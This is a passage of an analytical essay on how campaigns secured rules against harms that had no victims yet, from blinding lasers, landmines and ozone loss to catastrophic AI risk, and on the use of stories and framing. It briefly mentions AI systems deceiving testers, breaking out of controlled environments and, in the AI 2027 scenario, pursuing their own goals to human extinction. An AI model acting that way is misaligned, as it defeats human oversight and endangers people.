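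The protocol prohibits using or transferring lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but not making them. It also exempts blindness that other military lasers cause as a side effect, including lasers aimed at optical equipment. Armies could therefore keep their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, which the Pentagon called vital. They gave up a silent weapon that needed no ammunition, but they already had many other ways to stop an enemy soldier. The United States cancelled its rifle laser before the conference ended. Delegates also wrote a numerical threshold for blindness into the text, and one delegation said this would help its weapons designers.

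Doswald-Beck calls the ban on blinding lasers the first since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used in battle. That may be slightly overstated, since British warships had carried a dazzling laser in the early 1980s and the United States had sent three experimental lasers to Somalia. But the campaign succeeded without any casualties to point to. It also asked governments to give up very little, so the case shows only that they will accept an undemanding rule before there are victims.

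### Why landmines needed survivors

Landmines were much harder to ban, because armies had used them for generations and considered them legitimate and useful. Mines had also been killing civilians for decades before a ban became a serious prospect. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, founded in 1992, therefore had to change how people saw a familiar weapon. Doctors collected figures from field hospitals. Campaigners exhibited photographs of people who had lost limbs, and argued that mines rarely changed the outcome of a war and left farmland unusable for years afterwards.

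The talks on the UN convention resumed in 1996 and produced new restrictions but no ban. Canada then invited governments to negotiate separately, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. They signed a treaty in December 1997. China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States tried to weaken the text and then did not sign it. The military value of mines has continued to matter, even though the survivors' stories remain as terrible as ever. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

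Victims probably mattered more for landmines than for blinding lasers because the landmine campaign faced more resistance. No army yet relied on blinding lasers, so few officers had a reason to defend them. In 1980, David Collingridge described the general dilemma that a new technology is easy to control while its harms are still uncertain, but hard to control once they are obvious, because too many people depend on it by then. A campaign that starts before there are victims may therefore face less opposition, even though it has weaker evidence.

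### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. On 23 April 2013, a humanoid robot handed out stickers in London's Parliament Square for a new coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Academics had been warning about such weapons for years, but the issue gained political momentum only after Human Rights Watch took it up.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter has studied why some causes attract global campaigns and others don't, a question she introduces in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. Her research emphasises the power of a few leading organisations, whose choices smaller groups tend to follow. In arms control, the main ones are Human Rights Watch and the ICRC. Both campaigned against blinding lasers, which had no victims yet. Neither led a comparable campaign against depleted uranium ammunition, although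 veterans and civilians blamed it for serious illnesses. These organisations may choose causes they expect to win, so their support may not be what makes a campaign succeed. Even so, people who campaign on a risk without victims may gain more from convincing one such organisation than from convincing the public.

Gatekeepers' support has not been enough for the campaign on autonomous weapons, which copied much of its approach from the campaigns against landmines and lasers. The phrase "killer robots" attracted journalists, who often illustrated their stories with pictures of the Terminator, but it also let opponents say that the weapons did not exist yet. Landmines and lasers cause distinctive injuries, such as a lost leg or a destroyed retina, but an autonomous drone may fire the same missile as a drone under human control. The two drones may also look identical, because the difference is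 often in the software. A family could know that a drone had killed their son and never find out whether a person had chosen him as the target.

Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, criticise another argument borrowed from the campaign against landmines, that these weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers. If that is the objection, the weapons become acceptable once engineers solve the problem. Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first and object to letting a machine decide whom to kill, however accurate it is. This is closer to the case against laser weapons, which were very accurate but which the ICRC opposed because they blinded the soldiers they were aimed at.

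States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN convention since 2014. In 2021, a UN panel reported that drones capable of choosing their own targets had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The report did not make clear whether the drones had chosen these targets themselves or killed anyone. At the convention's review conference in December 2021, most countries wanted to negotiate a treaty, but decisions under the convention require consensus. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking negotiations, and listed 40 countries that had called for new law.

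By the next review conference, in November 2026, there was more support and more evidence of use. In September, according to a United Nations transcript, an expert group had agreed on the possible elements of an agreement, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of that work. Stanciuc's (2026) *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* reported campaigners as saying that armies had already tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* gave a more cautious account, in which activists said that drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in a few instances, but not on a wide scale.

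The conference ended on 21 November with states promising to "elaborate" an instrument, which may or may not be legally binding, by 2028. Russia had blocked formal negotiations all week, and the United States had proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

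The reports of use have therefore not ended the deadlock. They may even have strengthened it, because an army that finds a weapon useful in Ukraine has a better reason to keep it than an army that has only seen a prototype. But the reports are a poor test of how much victims can help a campaign, since campaigners still cannot point to a well-documented death that everyone agrees a machine caused without a human deciding to kill.

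Campaigners could leave the UN convention, as the landmine campaign did after one failed attempt. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* noted that the campaign on autonomous weapons had stayed for two cycles of review conferences, and it has now stayed for a third. A separate treaty would probably not include the main military powers. It might still have some influence, since most countries outside the landmine treaty used fewer mines after others had signed it.

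### Asteroids

Astronomers who wanted governments to look for dangerous asteroids also had to overcome the impression that they were talking about science fiction. In 1992, a NASA committee proposed an international search, but little money followed. Then, in July 1994, more than 20 fragments of a comet called Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter, as astronomers had predicted. They left dark marks, the largest about as wide as the Earth. During the same week, a committee of the House of Representatives voted to have NASA plan a ten-year search for nearby objects more than a kilometre across. In 1998, NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of asteroids that large, and in 2011 it announced that it had met the goal.

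The marks on Jupiter largely took the place of victims in this campaign, because they let people see what an impact could do to a planet. The science was also unusually settled, and astronomers could calculate the path of any asteroid they found. Taxpayers paid for the search, which cost NASA only a few million dollars a year at first, and no industry stood to lose from it.

In February 2013, a smaller object, about 20 metres wide, exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and around 1,500 people needed treatment, mostly for cuts from broken glass. NASA's yearly budget for this work had already grown about fivefold before anybody was hurt, from $4 million in 2009 to about $20 million in 2012. It then doubled to $40 million in 2014. In 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that posed no danger to the Earth. The impact shortened its orbit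 around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. The mission cost roughly $325 million.

Support for even cheap prevention has limits. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects more than 140 metres across by 2020. It did not provide enough money, and by the deadline NASA had found fewer than half.

### The Asilomar limits on genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974, he and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to suspend the most worrying experiments.

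About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger. Scientists would use sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory for riskier work, and would postpone the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants.

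Nobody knew whether the new organisms would be dangerous, and the participants disagreed about it throughout the meeting. The closest substitutes for victims were laboratory workers who had caught infections from ordinary germs. Lawyers warned the scientists that they might be liable if an employee fell ill, which made a hypothetical patient seem more real. The rules delayed the researchers' own experiments and made their laboratories more expensive.

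Scientists wrote the Asilomar rules themselves, which is the main reason not to read too much into the case. The organisers left biological weapons and wider ethical questions largely off the agenda, and many scientists wanted voluntary limits partly to avoid stricter ones from Congress. By the late 1970s, officials were already relaxing the guidelines as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe. This could mean that the original fears were exaggerated, or that starting cautiously was a sensible way to find out whether the work was safe.

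### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured such damage. In 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring, and satellite images of this "ozone hole" soon appeared around the world. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

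Skin cancer made the danger of ozone loss easy to understand. No doctor could trace a particular tumour to CFCs, so any victims could be counted only statistically, but Americans knew people with the disease, and doctors had just removed skin cancers from President Reagan's nose. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that uncontrolled ozone loss could eventually cause over 3 million extra deaths from skin cancer among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. When newspapers reported that the interior secretary favoured hats and sunglasses instead of a treaty, the public ridiculed him.

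By 1987, most experts accepted that CFCs could destroy ozone, but they had not yet established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The Montreal Protocol, signed that year, could set limits before the cause was known because it required governments to review the evidence regularly and let them tighten the limits. After scientists confirmed that CFCs caused the hole, governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely.

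The cost fell mainly on chemical companies and the manufacturers that used their products. The industry had fought regulation for years, but DuPont, the largest producer, accepted international limits in 1986. It could develop substitutes and would profit from selling them, and it preferred a global rule to an American one that spared its foreign competitors. By the time governments signed, the opposition was much weaker than in the 1970s.

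### What the cases have in common

The table compares these cases with catastrophic AI risk. Several of the entries are matters of judgement.

| Case | Familiar injury? | Visible precursor? | Expert agreement? | Cheap alternative? | Concentrated opposition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Yes, blindness | Weapons nearly in production | Largely | Yes, existing weapons | Weak after the US changed sides |
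| Landmines | Yes, lost limbs | Actual survivors | On the harm, not the military value | Partly | Strong, from major armies |
| Autonomous weapons | No distinctive one | Reports of use in war | No | Not for armies that want speed | Strong |
| Asteroids | Yes, explosions | Jupiter in 1994 | Yes | Yes, a telescope search | None |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, infection | No | No | Yes, safer laboratories | Weak |
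| Ozone loss | Yes, skin cancer | The ozone hole | Mostly | Yes, once industry had substitutes | Strong, then weak |
| Catastrophic AI risk | Death is familiar, the cause is not | The 2026 breaches, though people disagree about what they show | No | For testing, yes; for a halt, no | Strong |

Expert agreement helped in some of these cases, but biologists adopted limits without it. Cost and opposition better explain which campaigns succeeded. Campaigners won rules without past victims where opponents were weak or could profit from a substitute. Efforts to restrict autonomous weapons have stalled because powerful states want the weapons.

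Catastrophic AI risk most resembles the case of autonomous weapons. People again picture the Terminator, experts disagree about the danger, and a few rich companies and powerful governments expect to gain from the technology. Some AI researchers and company leaders have called for restraint, much as Berg and his colleagues did. But biologists depended on public grants, so a government agency could enforce the Asilomar limits without a new law. Leading AI companies raise most of their money privately, so conditions on public grants would have less effect on them.

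The chances also depend on which rule campaigners want. The laser protocol banned one use of lasers and let armies keep using them for other purposes. A requirement for outside safety tests would also let AI companies keep building and selling their products. California and New York have already passed laws on catastrophic AI risk, before any catastrophe. A ban on superintelligence would require the companies to abandon their main goal, and they would have no substitute to sell.

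AI campaigners would also gain less than the landmine campaign did from a treaty that the holdouts don't join. If a country clears its minefields and stops laying new ones, its children are safer even if Russia keeps its mines. An AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries with the leading developers, and a catastrophe that began in either could kill people in every country that signed.

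Most of these cases are well known because they ended with a rule. A list of five successful campaigns would look the same whether there had been ten attempts or 500, and failures are easy to forget. In July 1945, dozens of scientists on the American atomic bomb project signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. The United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities the following month. In the early 2000s, the ETC Group, a small campaigning organisation, called for a moratorium on nanotechnology, but no government imposed one. Estimating how often such campaigns succeed would require a list compiled before anyone knew the results, including campaigns that collapsed before they had a name.

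## Stories and moral frames that stand in for victims

The Red Cross used soldiers blinded by gas as stand-in victims in its campaign against laser weapons. Campaigners on other risks have used invented families, survivors of smaller disasters and the audience's own grandchildren in the same way. How well this works depends partly on the campaign's frame, meaning how it presents what the problem is, who is to blame and what should be done.

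### What a frame has to do

Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, divide framing into three tasks: diagnosing what is wrong and who or what caused it, proposing a remedy, and motivating people who already agree but have not acted.

In the 1980s, American peace groups agreed that nuclear weapons were a danger but disagreed about the main cause of the threat. Some blamed the defence industry or capitalism, others runaway technology, moral decline or one of the superpowers. A diagnosis limits the remedies that seem reasonable. For example, a group that blames capitalism is unlikely to think a treaty is enough. Frames are also more persuasive when they are clear and coherent, according to research summarised by Polletta and Chen (2011).

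Many movements use what the sociologist William Gamson called an injustice frame, in which people come to see an authority's actions as unjust and feel justified in resisting. Activists commonly do this by stressing what victims have suffered. Benford and Snow found injustice frames in most movements that want political or economic change, which would include campaigns on AI. They found little support for Gamson's broader claim that every movement's frame contains an injustice, since religious and self-help movements often do without one.

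A harm is an injustice only if someone is responsible for it. In a 1989 article on "causal stories" in Political Science Quarterly, the political scientist Deborah Stone explained how campaigners turn misfortune into someone's fault. She sorted these stories by whether anyone guided the action and whether anyone intended the result. Here are her four types, with invented AI examples.

| | Harm intended | Harm not intended |
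|---|---|---|
| **Guided action** | Intentional: a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus and releases it | Inadvertent: a company skips safety tests to beat a rival and loses control of its system |
| **Unguided action** | Mechanical: an automated weapon carries out orders that its makers wrote years earlier | Accidental: a freak hardware fault defeats every safeguard |

The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* treats a flood as a typical accident, and the harm caused by a company that puts profit ahead of controlling its pollution as intentional. Campaigners usually try to present a problem as something other than an accident, because nobody can be held accountable for bad luck.

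*The Narrative Policy Framework* (Shanahan, Jones and colleagues, 2018) sets out a method for studying political stories, whose characters include victims who suffer the harm, villains who cause it and heroes who promise to stop it. The moral is usually the policy that the storyteller wants. By the framework's definition, a policy story needs only one character and some reference to policy, so it doesn't need a victim. *Innovations and Future Directions for the Narrative Policy Framework* explains that researchers only later added a term, the "solidarity shift", for stories that centre on victims.

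Heroes may be more persuasive characters than victims. In experiments on climate change, Jones found that the more people liked a story's hero, the more they accepted the story's claims and proposed solution. He chose which story people read but couldn't control how much they liked the hero, so some may have liked the hero because they already agreed with the story. Blame also has some effect. Shanahan and colleagues report that stories about deliberate harm shifted opinion towards the storyteller's side, at least in the short term.

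### A story in which everyone is the victim

The thalidomide scandal had victims in the children with damaged limbs, a villain in the careless drug industry, a hero in Frances Kelsey, who had refused to approve the drug, and a moral in Senator Kefauver's bill.

The roles in *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are harder to assign. MIRI, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in it that such a system would probably wipe out humanity. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, looked for the winners and losers in this text and concluded that the losers are essentially all of humanity. Readers would be among the victims, but they have no grievance because the harm hasn't happened. For the same reason, a newspaper can't print a victim's photograph or interview one about what happened.

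MIRI partly fills the gap by accusing AI companies and researchers of not taking the problem seriously enough. In Stone's terms, this makes the feared disaster a result of neglect rather than an accident. The accusation also gives readers something to resent now. A drunk driver wrongs the pedestrians he narrowly misses, because he had no right to put them in danger. Similarly, a company that risks people's lives without asking them has arguably wronged them even if the catastrophe never comes.

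People resent drunk drivers because they know that drunk drivers kill. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is negligible will not feel wronged by it, so naming a villain cannot replace the argument that the danger is real. The heads of leading AI companies are also hard to portray as villains, since they have themselves called for slower development. Campaigners may be tempted to exaggerate their opponents' malice, which researchers call the "devil shift", but this could alienate company employees who might otherwise support them.

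### *The Day After*

Fiction can show people the victims of a disaster that hasn't happened. On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Almost all the main characters are dead or dying by the end. About 100 million people watched it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the makers cast around 65 of the 80 speaking parts locally because they wanted viewers to see what war would do to ordinary Americans.

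The film showed victims without clearly identifying a villain. According to Overpeck's *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (2012), the Defense Department wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war, so the filmmakers worked without the government's help. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties. Defenders of nuclear deterrence feared that the film would frighten the public into opposing Reagan's policies.

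*The Day After* did not have quite the effect that either side expected. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports nationwide telephone surveys conducted before and after the film on the evening of its broadcast. The film did not transform people's views of nuclear weapons or nuclear war. Messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and anti-nuclear groups also showed no sign of a new crusade. The one surprise was a rise in support that helped President Reagan.

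In *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed people two weeks before the film and again afterwards, and found larger effects. Nuclear war had become more salient to people, and they were more likely to say they would do something to prevent it. But they also felt less able to make a difference, thought they were less likely to survive a war and had less desire to survive one. Many of these changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the film's publicity contributed, but other news could have too. In the same week, new American missiles began arriving in West Germany, and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks.

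These two studies conflict less than they seem to. The telephone surveys mainly covered opinions about policy, which had little room to change because up to eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze by 1982. According to Powell's master's thesis at the University of Chicago, fear of imminent nuclear war had also peaked that year and was falling when the film appeared. Overpeck concludes that the film had little impact on opinion about a freeze but drew many people into the debate.

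The film's most important viewer may have been Reagan, who saw it at Camp David in October. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the film was one of several events that autumn that led to a "stark reversal" in the president's rhetoric and policy. Reagan did give a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984. But he wrote in his diary, as quoted by Mental Floss, that the film left him "greatly depressed" and that the United States must do all it could to have a deterrent. Soviet forces also shot down a Korean airliner in September and nearly mistook a NATO exercise for an attack in November. It is therefore impossible to say how much the film changed Reagan's mind.

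### *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a month-by-month history of the near future. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research until its systems outperform its staff and begin pursuing goals of their own. Readers then choose between two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing and AI kills almost everybody. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and humanity survives, although a small group ends up with enormous power.

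The scenario received a great deal of press coverage, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that such attention leads to public action. They argue that people underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI that rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. They infer this from general research rather than from a study of the scenario's readers. The scenario may also fail to prompt action because its main characters are a company, its systems and a few officials, and readers meet hardly any of the billions of people who die in the worse ending.

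Asking people to imagine an event can make it seem more likely. In an experiment by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), residents of an Arizona city either heard about the benefits of cable television or imagined themselves enjoying it. Those who had imagined it were more than twice as likely to subscribe later. A warning might work differently, because cable television was a pleasant product already for sale.

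Details can also make a story more convincing than it should be. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, although the chance of two events both happening can't be higher than the chance of either one.

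A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely once the previous one has happened, has only about an 11% chance of coming true in full. A reader who finds every step plausible should therefore not conclude that the whole story is plausible. The chance of catastrophe could still be higher than 11%, because catastrophe could also happen in other ways.

### The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Nuclear campaigners can also call on real survivors. In August 1946, *The New Yorker* gave a whole issue to John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, which followed six survivors through the bombing and its aftermath. Japanese survivors formed a national organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, in 1956. They have told their stories around the world for decades, and Nihon Hidankyo won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024.

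Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki stand in for the victims of a future war between nuclear-armed states, which would be far worse than the bombings they lived through. Audiences have to imagine the survivors' experience repeated in hundreds of cities. Survivors were prominent in the campaign for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 countries voted to adopt. No nuclear-armed country has joined it, and neither has Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection. The survivors seem to have had the most influence on governments without nuclear weapons.

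AI campaigners have no equivalent of the wartime memories that, according to Trippenbach and colleagues, helped *The Day After* move its audience. People engage more with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody remembers an attempted AI takeover. But those memories are a weak explanation for the film's success. Many of its viewers were too young to remember the war, and the surveys give little reason to think the film changed viewers' opinions on policy.

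The campaigns against nuclear weapons are also losing the advantage of having living survivors. By March 2025, fewer than 100,000 survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings were alive, and their average age was 86.

AI campaigners sometimes compare AI to known disasters without mentioning those disasters' victims. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of scientists and company leaders, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison showed how seriously the signatories took the danger, but it probably did less to help people imagine it, since most people know AI as something that answers questions rather than as a weapon like a nuclear bomb.

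### Children, grandchildren and legacy

Children can stand in for people who are not yet born, and they strengthen a campaign's case because they can suffer some of the harm themselves. In 1958, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance in the fallout from nuclear tests. They eventually gathered around 300,000 teeth and showed that the level was rising. When President Kennedy defended a treaty banning most nuclear tests in 1963, he told Americans that "our children and grandchildren are not merely statistics toward which we can be indifferent".

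Parents who worried about nuclear fallout could learn that it had reached their own child's teeth. AI campaigners have no equivalent measurement for the risk of extinction. They can only say that a child born in 2026 may live to see whatever happens, which is similar to the argument young people make when they sue governments over climate change.

Having children does not automatically make people care about the distant future. Thomas, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of parenthood on environmental attitudes and behaviour*, followed British adults before and after they had a baby. New parents did not generally become greener, and only those who already cared a lot about the environment became slightly keener to live sustainably after their first child. A campaigner who mentions somebody's grandchildren may therefore be reminding them of a concern they already have.

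Appeals to legacy prompt people to think about how they want to be remembered. In *How Will I Be Remembered?* (2015), Zaval, Markowitz and Weber asked some American adults to write a short essay about this. All participants had a chance to win $10 and could promise part of it to a charity that plants trees. Those who wrote the essay promised about $3.30 on average, compared with about $2.30 for the others. They were also more concerned about climate change, which cannot have been due to facts about the climate because the essay contained none.

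*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), a much larger test, found more modest effects. It compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action among more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased support for climate policies the most, but only by 2.6%. None of the methods made people do more of a tedious task that got real trees planted, and several made them do less.

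Legacy appeals are also an odd fit for extinction, since nobody would be left to remember anyone. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler treats the absence of later generations as a reason to care about extinction. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines that you will live a normal life but that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after your death. He thinks many people would lose interest in projects such as cancer research or writing books, because they depend on somebody coming later. If he is right, extinction would take something from present people even if it came after they died. Campaigners could then appeal to what people already value, without asking them to feel for strangers centuries from now.

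### Insiders as witnesses

A campaign that has no past victims to point to may still tell the stories of people who recognized a danger. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer for the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the launch of Challenger in 1986 because he feared that cold weather would make the seals fail. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, tells his story in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. It also tells the story of the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who said it had been hard to accept that his life's work might be dangerous.

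Insiders are persuasive partly because they seem to speak against their own interests. In an experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), a convicted criminal persuaded people when he argued for more powerful courts, but hardly at all when he argued for weaker ones. An AI researcher who gives up a well-paid job to warn the public has a similar advantage. Critics try to remove this advantage by saying that talk of dangerous AI advertises the product's power.

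However, insiders differ in what they have seen. Boisjoly knew of damaged seals from earlier flights. An AI researcher may have seen a system deceive its testers or break out of a controlled environment, but nobody has seen one take over the world. AI researchers' testimony is strongest on what happened inside their company, while their claims about a takeover are forecasts, like anyone else's. Even good evidence may not be enough. Boisjoly's managers overruled him, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

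### Fear and the feeling that action can work

Most of these stories are meant to frighten people. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 papers on such fear appeals, with over 27,000 participants. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions or behaviour by about 0.3 of a standard deviation on average. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people they could do something effective. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

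Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) were less optimistic in *Threatening communication*. They included only experiments that varied both the threat and people's sense that they could deal with it, and only a few studies qualified. In those studies, fear changed behaviour only when people also felt able to act. The two reviews may disagree partly because they cover different evidence, but both support telling people what they can do.

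It is harder to persuade people that they can do something effective about extinction than about smoking. A smoker has to believe that she can quit and that quitting will protect her. PauseAI suggests writing letters, protesting and donating, and insists that these actions have a real impact. All of them are easy, but somebody frightened of AI may doubt that a letter to a politician will have any effect on companies in California or China.

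Nuclear activists had the same difficulty. Benford and Snow describe how stressing the threat's severity and urgency made activists feel less able to prevent it. Many kept going by telling themselves they had a duty to act. *The Day After* also made people feel less capable while strengthening their intention to act. Duty might explain how both could happen, although it probably works better for committed activists than for television viewers.

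Fear may also do more to spread a message than to get people to do anything demanding. In the 63-country climate study, gloomy messages increased willingness to share information by about 12%, by far the largest effect, but did not increase the work people did to plant trees.

### Does fiction make a risk look like fiction?

Trippenbach and colleagues worry that films about heroes and robot armies could make an AI takeover seem unfit for serious debate. Opponents can exploit this association with fiction. Oldenburg and Papyshev point out that the investor Marc Andreessen links caution about technology with Frankenstein and the Terminator in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. PauseAI adds that audiences learn from films to expect a happy ending, because the machine usually makes a foolish mistake and the hero wins.

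People learn even from stories they know are invented. Braddock and Dillard (2016) combined many experiments on persuasive stories and found correlations of about 0.2 between reading or watching a story and changes in beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Fiction worked about as well as true stories. These correlations are well above the 0.05 found for identifying a victim, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because the story experiments usually compared a story with no story.

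Fiction can also prompt officials to ask whether something is possible. In June 1983, Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer that almost starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), the president asked his top general whether this could really happen, and the general reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on computer security. The film alone would not have been enough. It also mattered that someone could confirm the computers were vulnerable, and nobody can confirm in a week whether AI will escape human control.

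### When does a story become manipulation?

In October 1990, a 15-year-old girl told a group of members of Congress that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators in Kuwait and leave them to die. Politicians repeated her story while arguing for war. She turned out to be the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States, and a public relations firm had helped prepare her testimony. Investigators could not substantiate her story. People were right to feel deceived, and campaigners who rely on moving testimony risk similar distrust even when they are honest.

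Openly invented stories do not deceive people in this way, but critics can still object that they bypass reason. One answer comes from the philosopher Robert Noggle (1996), who argues that manipulating someone means trying to give them beliefs or feelings that the manipulator regards as unjustified. On this view, frightening someone is not always manipulative, because fear is a reasonable response to a serious danger. A doctor does nothing wrong by frightening a patient out of ignoring a tumour, but would be manipulative if they used the same warning about a mole they knew was harmless.

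Noggle's test excuses a campaigner who sincerely believes an exaggeration, so it is probably too lenient on its own. It also leaves a problem for anyone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, because a detailed story about the catastrophe may leave the audience thinking it is nearly certain, even if the storyteller never says so. *The Day After* is easier to defend because it showed what would follow if a war happened, without saying how likely one was. Its closing caption warned that a real attack would probably be worse. *AI 2027*, by contrast, forecasts that the dangerous events will happen, and soon. Its published forecasting methods let critics check the assumptions, but most readers will remember the story.

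## Who may speak for future people

A campaigner who tells stories about future victims also claims to speak for them. The political theorist Michael Saward calls this a representative claim, meaning a claim to speak for others that an audience may accept or reject. Elected politicians make such claims, but so do unelected people. One of Saward's examples is the singer Bono, who said he represented Africans who had no voice. Bono acknowledged that they had never asked him to and called it "cheeky", but said he hoped they were glad he did.

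Saward distinguishes between the people a speaker claims to represent and the speaker's picture of them. Bono's picture of poor Africans might be wrong, but a farmer in Malawi can say so, and newspapers can print her complaint. Voters have more control over a politician, whom they elect and can vote out. People born in 2150 can't choose a spokesman now or tell anyone he has misunderstood them.

### The objection and some replies

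Hartwich (2009), in *The rights of the future?*, objected to the World Future Council, a campaigning organisation that claimed to be "the voice of future generations". He argued that those generations cannot have a voice because they do not exist. He added that their rights are hard to define while the future is uncertain, and may conflict with the freedom of people alive now. In practice, a climate activist can say that the people of 2150 would want a stable climate, an oil company can say they would want the wealth that cheap energy brings, and nobody from 2150 can contradict either of them.

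One reply is that future people do badly when nobody speaks for them. The RSA's *Reclaiming the future* (2021) quotes the Brundtland Report, a 1987 UN study of sustainable development, on why people damage the environment: "We act as we do because we can get away with it." A poor spokesman may be better than none, but this reply doesn't help anyone choose between the activist and the oil company.

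Another reply is that the law already lets some people speak for others who cannot instruct them. Parents and guardians act for babies. *Appointing guardians to represent future generations* (Legal Planet, 2016) explains that trust law can provide a representative for future beneficiaries whose interests conflict with those of existing ones. It considers extending this to climate cases but concedes that doing so may be a stretch. Guardians and trustees also answer to a court that can remove them for misconduct, whereas no court can remove a campaigner for misrepresenting future people.

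Spokesmen can also claim only that future people will want what almost anyone would want, such as food, safety and the freedom to make their own decisions. This claim is harder to abuse but also less useful, since an activist and an oil company would both agree with it. Some philosophers would instead choose representatives whom future people could reasonably be expected to accept. For climate change, they suggest communities that it has already harmed, because their experience is closest to what later generations will face. No community has comparable experience of losing control of AI.

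Preventing extinction is an unusual case because later generations will exist to judge what campaigners did in their name only if the campaign succeeds.

### Lawyers whose clients do not exist

Bliss studied how lawyers deal with these problems in practice. For five months in 2021 and 2022, he observed the Legal Priorities Project, an organisation that students and a visiting professor founded at Harvard Law School in 2020. He sat in on 59 online meetings. Over three years, he also attended more than 20 conferences and workshops and carried out his 53 interviews.

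Lawyers who work for social change usually begin with a cause they care about or a community that wants help. These advocates began by asking where they could do the most good. They took this approach from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to help others as much as possible. They asked how many people a problem affects and how severely, whether others are neglecting it, and whether anyone can do much about it. They first concentrated on engineered pandemics, because lawsuits might stop unsafe laboratory work. They thought AI was very important and just as neglected, but harder to influence, and moved to it when new opportunities for legal and political action appeared.

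They also compared each plan with doing nothing. Before deciding whether to comment on a proposed UN declaration on future generations, they debated at length whether their comments would change anything and what else they could do with the time.

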